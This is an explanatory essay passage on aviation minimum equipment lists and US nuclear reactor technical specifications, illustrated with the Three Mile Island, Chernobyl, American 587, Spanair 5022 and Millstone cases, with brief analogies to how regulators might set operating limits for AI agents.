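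A listed fault can also be a symptom of an unlisted one, a possibility investigators had to consider after Spanair flight 5022 crashed in Madrid in 2008. The guidance therefore normally allows only qualified maintenance staff to diagnose a fault when choosing the entry that covers it.

AI deployments could face the same problem. If a developer relies on a screening model, an activity log and a human reviewer to keep an agent safe, a regulator would have to decide whether the agent may run when one of them is unavailable, or when two are.

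### Missing parts

A separate document, the configuration deviation list, names external parts, such as small fairings, that an aircraft may fly without because they are not structural. It also gives the penalty for each missing part. The FAA's guidance traces the list to informal "missing parts lists" of parts that crews or mechanics found missing after a flight.

The penalty often applies to weight or fuel. The hypothetical twin-engine aircraft in the earlier climb calculation had a weight limit of about 95 tonnes. If a missing fairing increased its drag by 1 per cent, the limit would fall by about 0.7 tonnes.

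Manufacturers may choose whether to produce such a list, and most do for large American-built aircraft. The FAA's certification engineers approve it as part of the flight manual or a supplement to it, so local inspectors don't approve it again for each airline. An airline may add restrictions but may not relax the manufacturer's. Mechanics must record each missing part in the maintenance log and put up a placard in the cockpit where the crew can see it.

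### From airline privilege to approved design change

The FAA dates the MEL to 1953, when it became available to airlines. At first, individual inspectors decided what to allow. According to Hessburg, two airlines with the same aircraft could have quite different lists, and the one with the stricter inspector would complain of favouritism. By the mid-1960s the FAA had centralised these decisions by issuing an MMEL for each large type.

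The FAA extended MELs to multi-engine air taxis in 1978 but left out single-engine commercial aircraft. These had simpler systems, there were many different types, and the agency lacked the staff to write MMELs for them. In 1985, in response to a question from the manufacturer Beech, it ruled that everything installed on an aircraft must work unless an MEL provides otherwise. Operators of single-engine air taxis could not have an MEL, so even a broken optional instrument would ground their aircraft. The FAA later acknowledged that this might have discouraged some of them from buying equipment that would have improved safety. The 1991 rule allowed them to use MELs.

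Under that rule, an MEL that the FAA has authorised also legally counts as an approved change to the type design and requires no new certification. For a private operator, the MEL and the letter of authorisation together count as a supplemental type certificate, like the one for a freighter conversion.

The manufacturers' association feared that people would read "change" as requiring full certification of every entry, at prohibitive cost, and proposed "deviation" instead. The FAA kept "change", reasoning that an aircraft flown under an MEL still meets the safety requirements for certification, even with something broken. The aircraft is therefore in a legitimate configuration of the design and needs no exemption from it. A mechanic can certify such an aircraft as airworthy. If the airline breaks one of the MEL's conditions, however, the aircraft is no longer legally airworthy, even if the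 fault endangers no one.

Conner Air Lines raised a different objection, that the FAA would be able to alter an aircraft's type certificate simply by amending an airline's operations specifications. The FAA answered that the MEL is a separate document, which such an amendment would not affect. But the agency can order an airline to revise the MEL itself. Its current guidance gives the airline 90 days, or less if inspectors think safety is at stake.

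## Reactor technical specifications

A reactor's technical specifications state which equipment must work, what the staff must do if it doesn't, and how long they have to do it. An airline can keep an aircraft at the gate until mechanics repair a fault, but a power reactor typically runs for 18 months or two years between refuellings. In that time pumps fail, valves stick, and staff take working equipment out of service to test it, so the specifications have to cover faults that arise during operation.

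### From the safety analysis to the licence

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires reactor licences to contain technical specifications but leaves most of their content to the regulator. The main rule, *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), dates from December 1968. It requires applicants to derive the specifications from the analyses in the safety analysis report and to summarise the reasons for each one. These summaries, known as the bases, are not part of the specifications. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may add any other specification it finds appropriate.

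Engineers derive the limit by working backwards from an accident. Suppose they have designed a containment, the sealed building around a reactor, to withstand a pressure of 50 pounds per square inch (psi) above the outside air. They calculate that steam from a ruptured coolant pipe would add 48 psi. The pressure before the accident can therefore be at most 2 psi, and if the gauge may be wrong by 0.5 psi, the operators must keep the reading at or below 1.5 psi. Nobody knows when a pipe will break, so the limit applies whenever the reactor is running.

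Safety limits, one of the categories of specification in Section 50.36, are bounds on process variables, such as temperature and pressure, that protect the physical barriers that guard against a radioactive release. The NRC publishes standard specifications for each major reactor type, and those for Westinghouse's pressurised-water reactors contain only two groups of safety limits, one to keep the fuel from overheating and one to cap the coolant pressure. If a plant exceeds a safety limit, its operators must shut down the reactor, and the company must notify the NRC, investigate the cause and wait for the Commission's permission to restart.

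Limiting safety system settings are the values at which automatic devices act. Engineers must choose each setting so that the device corrects the problem before the plant reaches a safety limit. A limiting condition for operation is the lowest equipment capability or performance level, such as two working sets of emergency pumps, at which a reactor may run without remedial action. Design features are materials and dimensions, such as the spacing between fuel assemblies in the storage pool, that would significantly affect safety if altered. Administrative controls cover organisation, procedures, records and reports.

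Surveillance requirements are the tests, calibrations and inspections that show the plant is meeting its limits. They matter most for emergency equipment, which usually stands idle and can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a standby pump fails unnoticed once every ten years on average. With a test every 92 days, each failure lasts about 46 days on average before it is found, so the chance that the pump is out of order at any given moment is 46 ÷ 3,650, or 1.3 per cent. Monthly tests would cut that to 0.4 per cent, but the pump would wear more and spend more time out of service for testing.

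### The four criteria for a limiting condition

A reactor has thousands of components, and most don't need a limiting condition. Since 1995, section 50.36 has required one for any item that meets at least one of four criteria:

| Criterion | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Control room instruments that detect a significant weakening of the coolant system's pressure boundary | Leak detectors |
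| 2 | A variable, design feature or operating restriction that an accident analysis takes as its starting condition | Containment pressure |
| 3 | Equipment on the main path by which the analysis brings an accident under control | Emergency cooling pumps |
| 4 | Equipment that experience or a risk assessment has shown to be significant to public health and safety | The standby system that shuts down a boiling-water reactor by injecting a neutron absorber |

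Criteria 2 and 3 concern only accidents and disturbances that break or threaten one of the barriers against a radioactive release.

Criterion 2 ties everyday operation most directly to the safety analysis. One example is the minimum coolant pressure in a pressurised-water reactor. Water boils more easily at low pressure, and a film of steam on the fuel would insulate it and let it overheat. The analysis of certain disturbances therefore assumes that the pressure starts at or above a minimum value. If the pressure drifts slightly below that value on an ordinary day, there is no visible effect, but the plant is in a state that the analysis did not cover, like the overweight aircraft that climbs well with both engines running.

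The idea carries over to AI fairly directly. If a developer tested an agent without access to payment tools and relied on that test to show the agent was safe, the lack of access would be an initial condition of the analysis, and a regulator applying Criterion 2 would make it an operating limit.

Criterion 3 leaves out backup equipment that the accident analysis doesn't rely on, but Criterion 4 brings some of it back in. When the NRC proposed the rule, an industry commenter objected that Criterion 4 went beyond the standard of adequate protection on which the other three were based. The agency's advisory committee on reactor safety had also asked for a clearer definition of "significant to public health and safety". The NRC kept the criterion, replying in the Federal Register (1995) that risk assessments of individual plants had revealed weaknesses that the accident analyses did not fully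 capture. The agency expected to refine the definition with experience, so for a time Criterion 4 depended more on judgement than the others.

### Pressure limits inside one another

The coolant pressures in the standard Westinghouse specifications show how the categories fit together. Individual plants substitute their own values, but these are typical, in psi above atmospheric pressure:

| Level | Pressure (psi) |
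|---|---|
| Limiting condition for operation, minimum | 2,200 |
| Normal operation | 2,235 |
| Automatic shutdown on high pressure | 2,385 |
| Safety valves open | 2,485 |
| Safety limit | 2,735 |

The reactor shuts down automatically, or trips, when coolant pressure reaches 2,385 psi, which is 150 psi above normal and 350 psi below the safety limit. The gap below the safety limit has to be large because the instruments need time to detect the pressure, the control rods need time to fall into the core, and the heat already in the fuel must pass into the water. Suppose the steam turbine stops suddenly and the coolant pressure rises by 60 psi per second. If the rise continues for three seconds after the pressure passes the trip setting, it reaches 2,385 + 180 = 2,565 psi. An instrument that reads 30 psi too low would delay the trip and raise the peak to 2,595 psi, which is still 140 psi below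 the safety limit, even without counting the safety valves.

The safety limit is about 110 per cent of the design pressure, which is below the pressure at which the coolant system would be likely to burst. Engineers test the system at about 125 per cent of the design pressure before the reactor first operates, so exceeding the safety limit need not cause a leak. But it means that the automatic protection and the safety valves together failed to limit the pressure as predicted, which helps explain why the company needs the NRC's permission to restart.

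### One failed cooling train

Emergency core cooling pumps water into the reactor if a pipe breaks. A Westinghouse plant has two sets of pumps, valves and pipes, called trains, for this job, and either can do it alone. The accident analysis assumes that one train fails when it is needed, so the standard specifications require both to be ready whenever the reactor is producing power or its coolant is still above 350°F (177°C).

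Suppose a pump in one train fails a test at 8 a.m. on Monday. The other train could still cool the core, but the plant could no longer withstand the extra failure that the analysis assumes. The specifications set a required action (restore the train) and a completion time (72 hours from discovery of the fault). If mechanics repair the pump and show that it works by 8 a.m. on Thursday, the plant does not have to reduce power. According to the bases, the 72 hours reflect an NRC reliability evaluation and are a reasonable time for many such repairs.

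If the pump is still broken on Thursday morning, the operators must stop the nuclear chain reaction by 2 p.m. and cool the reactor below 350°F by 8 p.m. At that point the specifications require only one cooling train, because there is less heat to remove and the pressure is lower. The reactor then meets its limits again and can stay in that state while the repair continues.

The 72 hours can also apply when both trains have faults, for example a failed pump in one and a failed valve in the other, as long as the remaining parts can deliver the full flow of one train. If they can't, a general shutdown provision applies. It also applies when a fault fits none of the listed conditions, or when the staff fail to complete a required action and the specifications don't say what to do next. The operators have one hour to prepare. They must stop the chain reaction within 7 hours of the provision taking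 effect, cool the reactor below 350°F within 13 hours and below 200°F (93°C) within 37.

The hour of preparation gives the operators time to coordinate the drop in output with the grid's controllers. They can't just switch everything off, because the fuel keeps producing heat, about 6 per cent of full power just after shutdown and about 0.5 per cent after a day. The default response to an unlisted fault is therefore a controlled move to a safer state. An AI agent that reached a cap halfway through a job would need a similar procedure.

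### Completion times set by a risk model

The fixed completion time is 72 hours regardless of what else is out of order elsewhere in the plant. Some US plants may instead calculate a longer one from a probabilistic risk assessment, a computer model that combines the failure rates of individual components to estimate how often serious accidents would occur. Its main result is the core-damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor core. Taking equipment out of service raises this frequency. The risk added by an outage is:

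added core-damage probability = rise in core-damage frequency per year × length of outage in years

The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, wrote the guidance for these calculations, and the NRC approved it in 2007. The guidance caps the added probability of core damage at 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000, and limits the outage to 30 days however small the risk. If a failed component raises the core-damage frequency by 10⁻³ per year, the added probability reaches its cap after 3.65 days.

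| Rise in core-damage frequency per year | Time to add 10⁻⁵ | Longest outage |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.65 days | 3.65 days |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.3 days | 7.3 days |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 18.25 days | 18.25 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 36.5 days | 30 days |

The guidance also caps the added probability of a large early release of radioactivity at 10⁻⁶, and a plant must use whichever limit it reaches first. A plant may not deliberately enter a state in which its total core-damage frequency is 10⁻³ per year or more, so only an unplanned failure could lead to the case in the table's top row.

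If another component fails during a repair, the staff recalculate the deadline. Suppose a failed pump raises the core-damage frequency by 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year, which allows 18.25 days for the repair. After five days, the plant has used 27 per cent of its risk allowance. Then an emergency generator fails, and the combined increase becomes 8 × 10⁻⁴ per year. The remaining 73 per cent now lasts only 3.3 days, so the deadline changes from day 18 to day 8. Airline staff have no comparable method for aircraft with several deferred faults.

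The calculation depends on the quality of the model and excludes any failure the model omits, such as one caused by an unexpected connection between two systems. The cap also applies to each outage separately. At a plant with a normal core-damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, one outage at the cap would add half a year's ordinary risk, and ten would add five years' worth. The guidance therefore also requires plants to review the accumulated risk periodically.

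A regulator could use the same formula to cap an AI agent's running time if it had an estimate of the risk added per hour. Reactor engineers base their estimates on decades of failure records for pumps, valves and generators.

### What a plant may change alone

Technical specifications cover only part of what the safety analysis report describes. The eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* governs changes to the rest. A company may alter the plant or its procedures, or run a test that the report doesn't describe, without asking the NRC first, but only if doing so requires no amendment to the technical specifications and meets none of eight further conditions.

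Four of the conditions concern known risks. The company needs a licence amendment if a change would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident analysed in the report, the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either. Two concern new risks and apply if the change could cause a different type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result, from any in the report. The seventh applies if the change would exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier against radioactive release, and the eighth applies if the company departs from the report's methods of analysis.

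Suppose a company wants to replace a worn emergency pump at its reactor. If the new pump is as reliable and delivers the same flow as quickly, the company can probably install it on its own authority. If the new pump takes ten seconds longer to start, water reaches the core later in an accident, and the fuel may get hotter than the report calculated. The company would then have to work out whether more radioactivity could escape, and how much more. If the report assumes that an operator opens a valve within ten minutes, a new checklist that slows this down also needs an evaluation.

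The condition about methods stops a company from making a change look safe by calculating its effects differently. The company can modify an element of its method if the results are conservative or essentially the same. It can switch to another method only if the NRC has approved that method for the purpose. An AI developer could create the same problem by replacing a difficult safety test with an easier one just before testing a new model.

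For each change it makes without prior NRC approval, the company must write an evaluation explaining why no licence amendment was necessary. It must keep the records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and send the NRC a summary of its changes at least every 24 months. The NRC may therefore learn of a mistaken evaluation only well after the change.

### Departing from the specifications in an emergency

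Section 50.54(x) lets a plant depart from its technical specifications in an emergency if the action is reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety. Staff must also see no immediate alternative that complies with the licence and gives adequate or equivalent protection. The NRC added this provision in 1983, four years after the accident at Three Mile Island.

If a specification requires a valve to stay closed, but the staff can see no other way to get water to an overheating core, they may open it. At an operating plant, a licensed senior operator must approve the action first, and the company must report it to the NRC as soon as practical and always within an hour. An aircraft captain has more freedom, because the emergency rule for pilots doesn't require them to look for an alternative that complies.

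### How the specifications grew, and why the NRC cut them

The 1968 rule set out where specifications should come from but included no clear test of what to leave out. From 1969, the NRC and its predecessor increasingly put almost every requirement for running a reactor into the specifications, including many that did not come from the safety analysis. Changing any of them required a licence amendment, and applications for amendments rose several-fold. The NRC concluded in the Federal Register that this paperwork had distracted its own staff and those at the plants from the most important requirements.

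A licensing appeals board had taken a narrower view in a 1979 case about the Trojan plant in Oregon, holding that technical specifications were for conditions necessary to prevent an abnormal event from immediately threatening public health and safety. In 1982 the NRC proposed dividing the specifications into two classes. The more important class would have stayed in the licence, while companies could have changed most of the supplemental class without prior approval. The NRC put the proposal aside, partly because it struggled to define the boundary between them.

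Studies by an NRC task group and an industry committee then recommended criteria for limiting conditions. In 1987 the NRC published three criteria for comment, along with a list of systems to keep because experience and risk assessments had shown they were important. That list later became Criterion 4. In 1992 the NRC issued improved standard specifications for five groups of reactor designs, and the 1995 rule added all four criteria to section 50.36.

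A company could now ask to move a limiting condition out of the licence, together with its required actions and tests, if the condition met none of the criteria. These requirements would go into a document that the company controls, often the safety analysis report. The company must still follow them, but section 50.59 may let it change them without a licence amendment. The NRC expected this voluntary conversion to improve safety by focusing attention and preventing some unnecessary shutdowns, which strain equipment and operators.

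One commenter argued that shorter specifications would weaken enforcement and make companies less attentive to safety. The NRC answered that it could still inspect plants and enforce the relocated requirements. The same commenter warned that fewer licence amendments would mean fewer chances for the public to take part. The NRC replied that the public could take part in the review of any amendment that moved a requirement out of the licence. That is true, but later changes to the requirement may not need an amendment, in which case the public has no such review to take part in.

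The commenter also attacked the NRC's main justification, which was that the overgrown specifications harmed safety to an extent it could not quantify. "Perhaps if it is unquantifiable," the commenter wrote, "the alleged adverse impact does not really exist." The NRC conceded the uncertainty but said this would not stop it from making improvements. The NRC's argument about divided attention is plausible, but it offered no measurements to support the claim. An AI regulator that made every setting of an agent a licence condition could expect a similarly large number of amendments, probably arriving faster, since developers update agents far more often than companies modify reactors.

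### Specifications for new kinds of reactor

Section 50.36 suits water-cooled reactors, which make up most of those the NRC has licensed. Criterion 1, for example, concerns the pressure boundary of the coolant system, but some newer designs use molten salt or liquid metal at low pressure. Part 53, a set of licensing rules for all reactor technologies, became final on 30 March 2026, and applicants can choose it instead of the older rules.

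The eCFR's *§ 53.710 Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components* relies on the applicant's classification of the plant's equipment by its role in safety instead of a four-criteria test. The specifications must set a limiting condition and surveillance requirements for every item in the safety-related class. A limiting condition is the lowest performance at which the equipment can keep the analysed accidents within the safety criteria. If the plant doesn't meet it, the company must shut down the plant or take the remedial action that the specifications permit, as under the older rule.

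This section of Part 53 requires operating limits that keep the plant able to perform its safety functions, and limits on the amount of radioactive material in the reactor and its supporting systems that an accident could release. It doesn't use the term "safety limit". Limits on quantity make sense for designs whose safety case depends partly on being small, because a reactor can't release more material than it contains.

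Equipment that matters to safety but falls outside the safety-related class has looser requirements. The company must control how staff configure and maintain it, name who may authorise configuration changes, and ensure that every affected department knows of and approves each change. This resembles the supplemental class that the NRC proposed in 1982. The new rule separates the two groups using the equipment classification from the safety analysis, so an error there could leave an important item without a limiting condition.

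### The changes proposed in 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise all its regulations. The largest resulting proposal on reactor licensing, published on 16 July 2026, would change section 50.59 but is not yet final. The NRC took comments until 31 August and, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), planned to issue the final rule on 26 February 2027. A second proposal followed in September. Its main changes, as listed in gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026), include earthquake design and the reporting of non-emergency events but not technical specifications.

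The NRC's July proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let companies use risk models to decide whether a change needs a licence amendment. Companies currently rely mostly on engineering judgement to decide whether an increase in accident frequency or equipment malfunctions is "minimal", because the NRC declined in 1999 to allow risk models for this purpose. Under the proposal, a company could instead show that a change raises the core-damage and large-release frequencies only slightly. The model would have to cover the change fully, and the NRC must already have accepted it for an earlier application. The plant would also have to preserve its safety margins and layers of protection. The other six conditions for an amendment would remain, although the NRC would loosen the one about methods of analysis.

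At present, switching to a more accurate method of analysis can require an amendment. The NRC argues that this discourages companies from using modern simulations. Under the proposal, it could approve a company's programme for checking its models against data and estimating their errors. The company could then adopt, without a separate NRC review, any new method that passes those checks.

The NRC says the programme would maintain safety, but the present rule also protects margins hidden in older methods. If an old method predicts a peak fuel temperature 100 degrees too high, the reactor has 100 degrees of protection that the specifications don't show. A more accurate method reveals that margin, and a company may then want to use the margin to run the reactor harder. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in its announcement that the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism".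 Whether a particular margin is unnecessary depends on how accurate the new method is in untested conditions.

The proposal's major changes do not include section 50.36, but the limits set under it could still change because they depend on which accidents engineers must analyse. The NRC wants to define more precisely which events belong in a reactor's design basis, using thresholds backed by data. It would also drop the specific requirement to analyse the sudden ejection or fall of a control rod, and let applicants propose a different accident to test the systems that control the chain reaction. If a starting condition matters only to an accident that a plant no longer has to analyse, it no longer meets Criterion 2, and the company could ask to remove the limit from its licence.

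## Evidence from accident investigations and violation records

Accident investigations show how people use operating limits in practice. Some crews broke a limit without knowing it, some misunderstood what it protected against, and some complied with it but faced a danger it didn't cover. Violation records cover many more events, but in much less detail.

### Two closed valves at Three Mile Island

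A pressurised-water reactor passes its heat to steam generators, which need a constant supply of water. On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying this water stopped at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The plant had three emergency pumps for this situation, and its technical specifications required the pumps and their pipework to be ready whenever the reactor was running. All three started automatically, but a closed valve on each of the two emergency lines kept the water from reaching the steam generators.

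According to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, published by the local campaign group TMIA, 14 seconds into the accident an operator saw that the emergency pumps were running but missed the two lights that showed the closed valves. A maintenance tag hid one of the lights. A shift supervisor later testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, and staff made no systematic check of the valves when shifts changed.

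Staff had closed the valves for a test two days earlier and had probably failed to reopen them, so the plant may have broken its operating limit because of a test meant to confirm that it was meeting that limit.

An operator opened the closed valves after eight minutes, and the delay had little effect on the outcome. Most of the damage came from a relief valve that stuck open and let coolant escape for more than two hours. The operators thought the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that equipment failures had started the accident and that poorly trained staff had turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious one. The closed valves mattered mainly because they distracted the operators and showed how loosely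 the company kept track of its safety equipment.

In October 1979, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, the NRC issued a notice of violation and recommended a fine of $155,000, the most the law allowed. The clean-up cost about $1 billion. Congress raised the maximum the next year, from $5,000 to $100,000 per violation. The NRC also told plants to have a second person verify that equipment was back in service after a test, and to install reliable indicators of emergency feedwater flow.

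### A limit that Chernobyl's operators could not read

Control rods absorb neutrons and so slow a reactor's chain reaction. The reactors at Chernobyl had a minimum operating reactivity margin, which was roughly the absorbing capacity in the core, counted in equivalent rods. At full power the margin had to be at least 26 to 30 rods. The staff needed the chief engineer's permission to go below 26, and at 15 they had to shut the reactor down immediately.

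The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) combines a reassessment by the agency's nuclear safety advisory group with the findings of a Soviet commission. Both describe how hard it was for operators to know the reactor's operating reactivity margin, which is measured in equivalent control rods. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk, used some 4,000 measurements and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. The designers had not connected the margin to any alarm or automatic shutdown. On the day before the accident, the reactor ran for more than six hours with a recorded margin below 15 rods, but the figures from that period were unreliable because the program left out 12 of the control rods.

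That night the staff were preparing to test whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the plant's pumps. The reactor's power fell almost to zero, and they withdrew rods to raise it to 200 megawatts of heat. At 01:22:30 on 26 April 1986, the computer stored a set of readings on tape. After the accident, specialists used the tape to calculate that the margin had been 8 rods. A calculation started at 01:22:30 would have finished far too late to warn anyone. An engineer pressed the emergency shutdown button 70 seconds after the recording, for reasons the commission could not establish, and the reactor exploded within seconds.

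The operators also misunderstood what the limit was for. The plant's procedures presented the margin as a way to keep power even throughout a core 7 metres high and nearly 12 metres wide. But with few rods in the core, steam also sped up the chain reaction much more strongly. In addition, each rod had a graphite section below its absorbing section. When a fully withdrawn rod started to move in, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the channel. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the rod at first sped up the reaction in the lower core.

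Calculations made after the accident show how the margin affected an emergency shutdown, in which the rods took 18 seconds to go fully in:

| Margin (equivalent rods) | Effect of the emergency shutdown on the chain reaction |
|---|---|
| About 30 | Strong reduction |
| About 15 | Only a small reduction in the first 6 seconds |
| 7 | Increase for the first 8 seconds |

The rules required a shutdown when the margin was low, but once the margin had fallen far enough, shutting down was itself dangerous. A regulator who sets a limit therefore has to check that the required action still works after someone has gone well past the limit.

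Obeying the rules might not have prevented an accident either. The Soviet commission described a reactor running at full power with a permissible margin of 26 rods. After a fault, its automatic controls would cut power to 200 or 300 megawatts. Xenon, a fission by-product that absorbs neutrons, would then build up, and rods would have to be withdrawn to compensate. Within about an hour the margin could fall below 15 rods, and an attempt to shut down the reactor could then end in a similar accident.

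Some of the designers knew about the problem. Tests in 1983 at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania, had revealed the effect of the graphite sections. The chief design organisation told other plants that it planned to let operators fully withdraw at most 150 rods (Chernobyl's Unit 4 had 211 in total) and to keep the rest at least half a metre inside the core, but the operating procedures never included these limits.

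### What counts as a violation

In 1986 Soviet officials blamed the Chernobyl accident on an extremely improbable combination of rule-breaking by the staff, and the IAEA's advisory group found their account plausible. By 1992 the group had withdrawn several of the charges. No rule prohibited sustained operation below 700 megawatts, though officials had told the group that one did. At low power, the procedures required the staff to disable an automatic shutdown linked to the turbines, as they had done. No document prohibited running all eight main pumps, although the flow through some of them did exceed a limit.

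The two reports in the IAEA volume disagree about whether the staff broke the rules by isolating the emergency core cooling system for the test. The advisory group says that the chief engineer could authorise this and did. The Soviet commission counts it as a violation of a different clause in the procedures. Both think it made no difference to the accident. Since two expert bodies disagree on the number of violations in such a closely studied reactor accident, inspectors' tallies of minor events deserve some caution.

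The advisory group did not clear the operators, who had planned to run the test at 700 megawatts and changed the procedure on the spot when they couldn't reach that level. There is also some doubt about whether inserting the rods started the runaway. The Soviet commission concluded that it did, but the institute that designed the reactor calculated that this effect alone was too weak to damage the fuel. The advisory group considered the rods a probable and decisive contributor, and said that the defect would be unacceptable even if something else had triggered the accident.

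After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet authorities changed both the operating limits and the reactor design. They raised the normal reactivity margin to between 43 and 48 control rods and the shutdown threshold to 30, displayed the margin numerically in the control room, and set a minimum of 700 megawatts for steady operation. Engineers redesigned the rods, cut their insertion time to 12 seconds, and added a separate set that can be inserted within 2.5 seconds. A representative of the reactor's scientific managers later concluded that "the safety of nuclear power plants cannot be based on instructions".

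The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had its staff review whether administrative controls, including the rules for approving tests and bypassing safety systems, were enough to keep American plants within their safe operating envelope.

### A speed that pilots trusted too much

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, flew into the turbulent wake of another airliner shortly after leaving New York. The first officer pushed the rudder pedals hard one way and then the other several times. The tail fin broke off, and the crash killed all 260 people on board and five on the ground.

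The aircraft was flying at about 250 knots, below its manoeuvring speed, and the crew had not broken a speed limit. Manoeuvring speed protects the structure against a single input in one direction, as the earlier calculation for a hard pull on the controls showed. Many pilots thought the protection was broader. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in findings that the FAA (2022) reproduces, described a widespread misunderstanding among pilots about how far the structure is protected from full or abrupt control inputs below that speed.

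An aircraft's structure must withstand an ultimate load 1.5 times its limit load, which is the greatest load engineers expect in service. FlightGlobal's *NTSB says design must be modified and that airline's training also contributed* reports that the fin broke at twice its limit load, about a third above its ultimate load. The certification rules had not required the manufacturer to consider repeated rudder reversals by a pilot. They were written on the assumption that, at that speed, pilots would use the rudder heavily only to keep the aircraft straight after an engine failure.

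There had been a warning in 1997, when the crew of another American Airlines A300-600, Flight 903, reversed the rudder while recovering from a stall. They may have loaded the fin beyond its ultimate load, but the aircraft landed.

The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) gives the probable cause as the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs". It lists two contributing factors, first the A300-600's rudder system, which responded to light pressure and small pedal movements at high speed, and then American Airlines' training programme for recovering from upsets. The board's staff had listed the training first, but the board reversed the order over the objections of two members, according to an NTSB letter.

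During the investigation, the board asked the FAA to have airlines retrain their pilots. The proposed warning was that a nearly full rudder movement followed by one in the opposite direction can overload the fin even below manoeuvring speed (AINonline, 2008). In 2010 the FAA added manual wording to make the same point to pilots of other aircraft types. In 2022 it also changed the design rules to require manufacturers of new airliners to show that the structure can withstand a rudder reversal. The design rule is probably the stronger protection, because a warning depends on a startled pilot remembering it, but the rule does not protect aircraft already certified.

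### A deferred fault in Madrid

The crew of Spanair Flight 5022, an MD-82, were about to take off from Madrid on 20 August 2008 when they noticed a temperature probe overheating and returned to the gate. The probe's heater keeps ice off it in flight and should stay off on the ground. The airline's minimum equipment list allowed flight with a broken probe heater outside icing conditions. Mechanics disconnected the heater's power, deferred the repair and released the aircraft.

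The list's entry covered a heater that didn't work, but this one was working at the wrong time, which suggested that part of the electrical system was operating as if the aircraft were already in the air. One relay signalled to both the probe heater and the takeoff warning system whether the aircraft was on the ground. The warning system sounds an alarm if the crew start a takeoff with the flaps in the wrong position, and it has to be silent in flight.

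On the second attempt the crew forgot to extend the flaps, did not catch the error when running their checklists and heard no alarm. The aircraft stalled just after takeoff, and 154 of the 172 people on board died. Spain's accident investigation commission attributed the crash to the crew's errors and the alarm's failure to sound. It considered a fault in the relay the most likely link between that failure and the hot probe, but could not prove it.

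The minimum equipment list did not allow the aircraft to leave with a broken takeoff warning system. If the mechanics had traced the probe's overheating to the relay, they would have had to repair the relay. Instead they disconnected the probe's heater, which removed the only visible sign of the fault. The probe had also overheated on earlier flights that week, so they had more than one chance to look for the cause.

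Testing the warning before every flight would have been a better check, because it would not have depended on the diagnosis. An MD-82 crashed in Detroit in 1987 after its crew left the flaps up and the warning did not sound, and the manufacturer then advised airlines to test the warning before every flight. Spanair's procedures called for the test less often, and the Spanair crew did not repeat it after returning to the gate. Within about ten weeks of the Madrid crash, European regulators made the test compulsory before every flight for this family of aircraft.

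### Refuelling at Millstone

Used fuel continues to give off heat, so during a refuelling outage staff move it to a pool with its own cooling system. The safety analysis report for Unit 1 at Millstone, in Connecticut, assumed that they would normally move about a third of the core. For years they routinely moved the whole core, and sometimes began sooner after shutdown than the analysis allowed. No accident resulted, but nobody had shown that the pool's cooling system could handle the extra heat if part of the system failed.

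George Galatis, an engineer at the company, had objected to the practice. *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (Thompson, 1997) reports that recognition of the practice in 1995 led the NRC to question the whole system under which companies change their plants without prior approval.

That system depends on an accurate safety analysis report, because section 50.59 requires companies to compare each change with what the report describes. Thompson, then the NRC's acting head of operations, acknowledged that companies had not included all new analyses when updating their reports, and that the agency had not enforced the updating rule in a way that made them do so. If a company adds a cooling line but leaves it out of the report, later changes to that line may never be evaluated. An AI developer would create the same gap by changing an agent's tools without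 updating its safety documents.

The NRC's staff also proposed that a company that found its plant did not match the report could correct the mismatch at the first suitable opportunity. If it did not, the staff would treat the mismatch as a change the company had chosen to make, and require an evaluation. If the evaluation showed that the change needed NRC approval, an operating plant could normally keep running, as long as its essential equipment worked and the company applied for a licence amendment within days. Once shut down, the plant could not restart until the company had fixed the mismatch or obtained approval.

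The industry strongly opposed several of the staff's positions. The rule at the time required approval if the probability of an accident "may be increased", and the staff read this to include any case in which the company was unsure. NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1998) notes that a strict reading would waste effort on trivial changes, while a loose one could let safety margins erode, especially when changes accumulate. Ten changes that each raised the frequency of an accident by 5 per cent would together raise it by 63 per cent. The revised rule of 1999 allowed changes without approval if they caused no more than a "minimal" increase.

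Thompson maintained that the staff had found problems with only a small share of the changes that companies evaluate. That may be right, but the NRC had missed Millstone's practice for years and could have missed problems elsewhere too. It fined Millstone's operator $2.1 million in 1997 for many violations at the site. Unit 3 restarted in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, but Unit 1 never ran again.

### What US reactors must report

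Two sections of the federal regulations specify which events companies must report to the NRC and how soon. Section 50.72, which the agency introduced after Three Mile Island, covers urgent notifications by telephone. A company must report within one hour if it declares an emergency or departs from its technical specifications to protect the public, and within four hours if it begins a shutdown that the specifications require. It must report certain less urgent matters within eight hours, such as finding that the plant is in an unanalysed condition that significantly degrades safety.

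Section 50.73 requires companies to file a written licensee event report within 60 days of discovering a reportable event. Reportable events include any operation or condition in the previous three years that the technical specifications prohibited. The report must give the cause, assess the safety consequences and describe what the company will do to prevent a recurrence. Companies need not report a breach of a purely administrative requirement, or a late test that the equipment passed.

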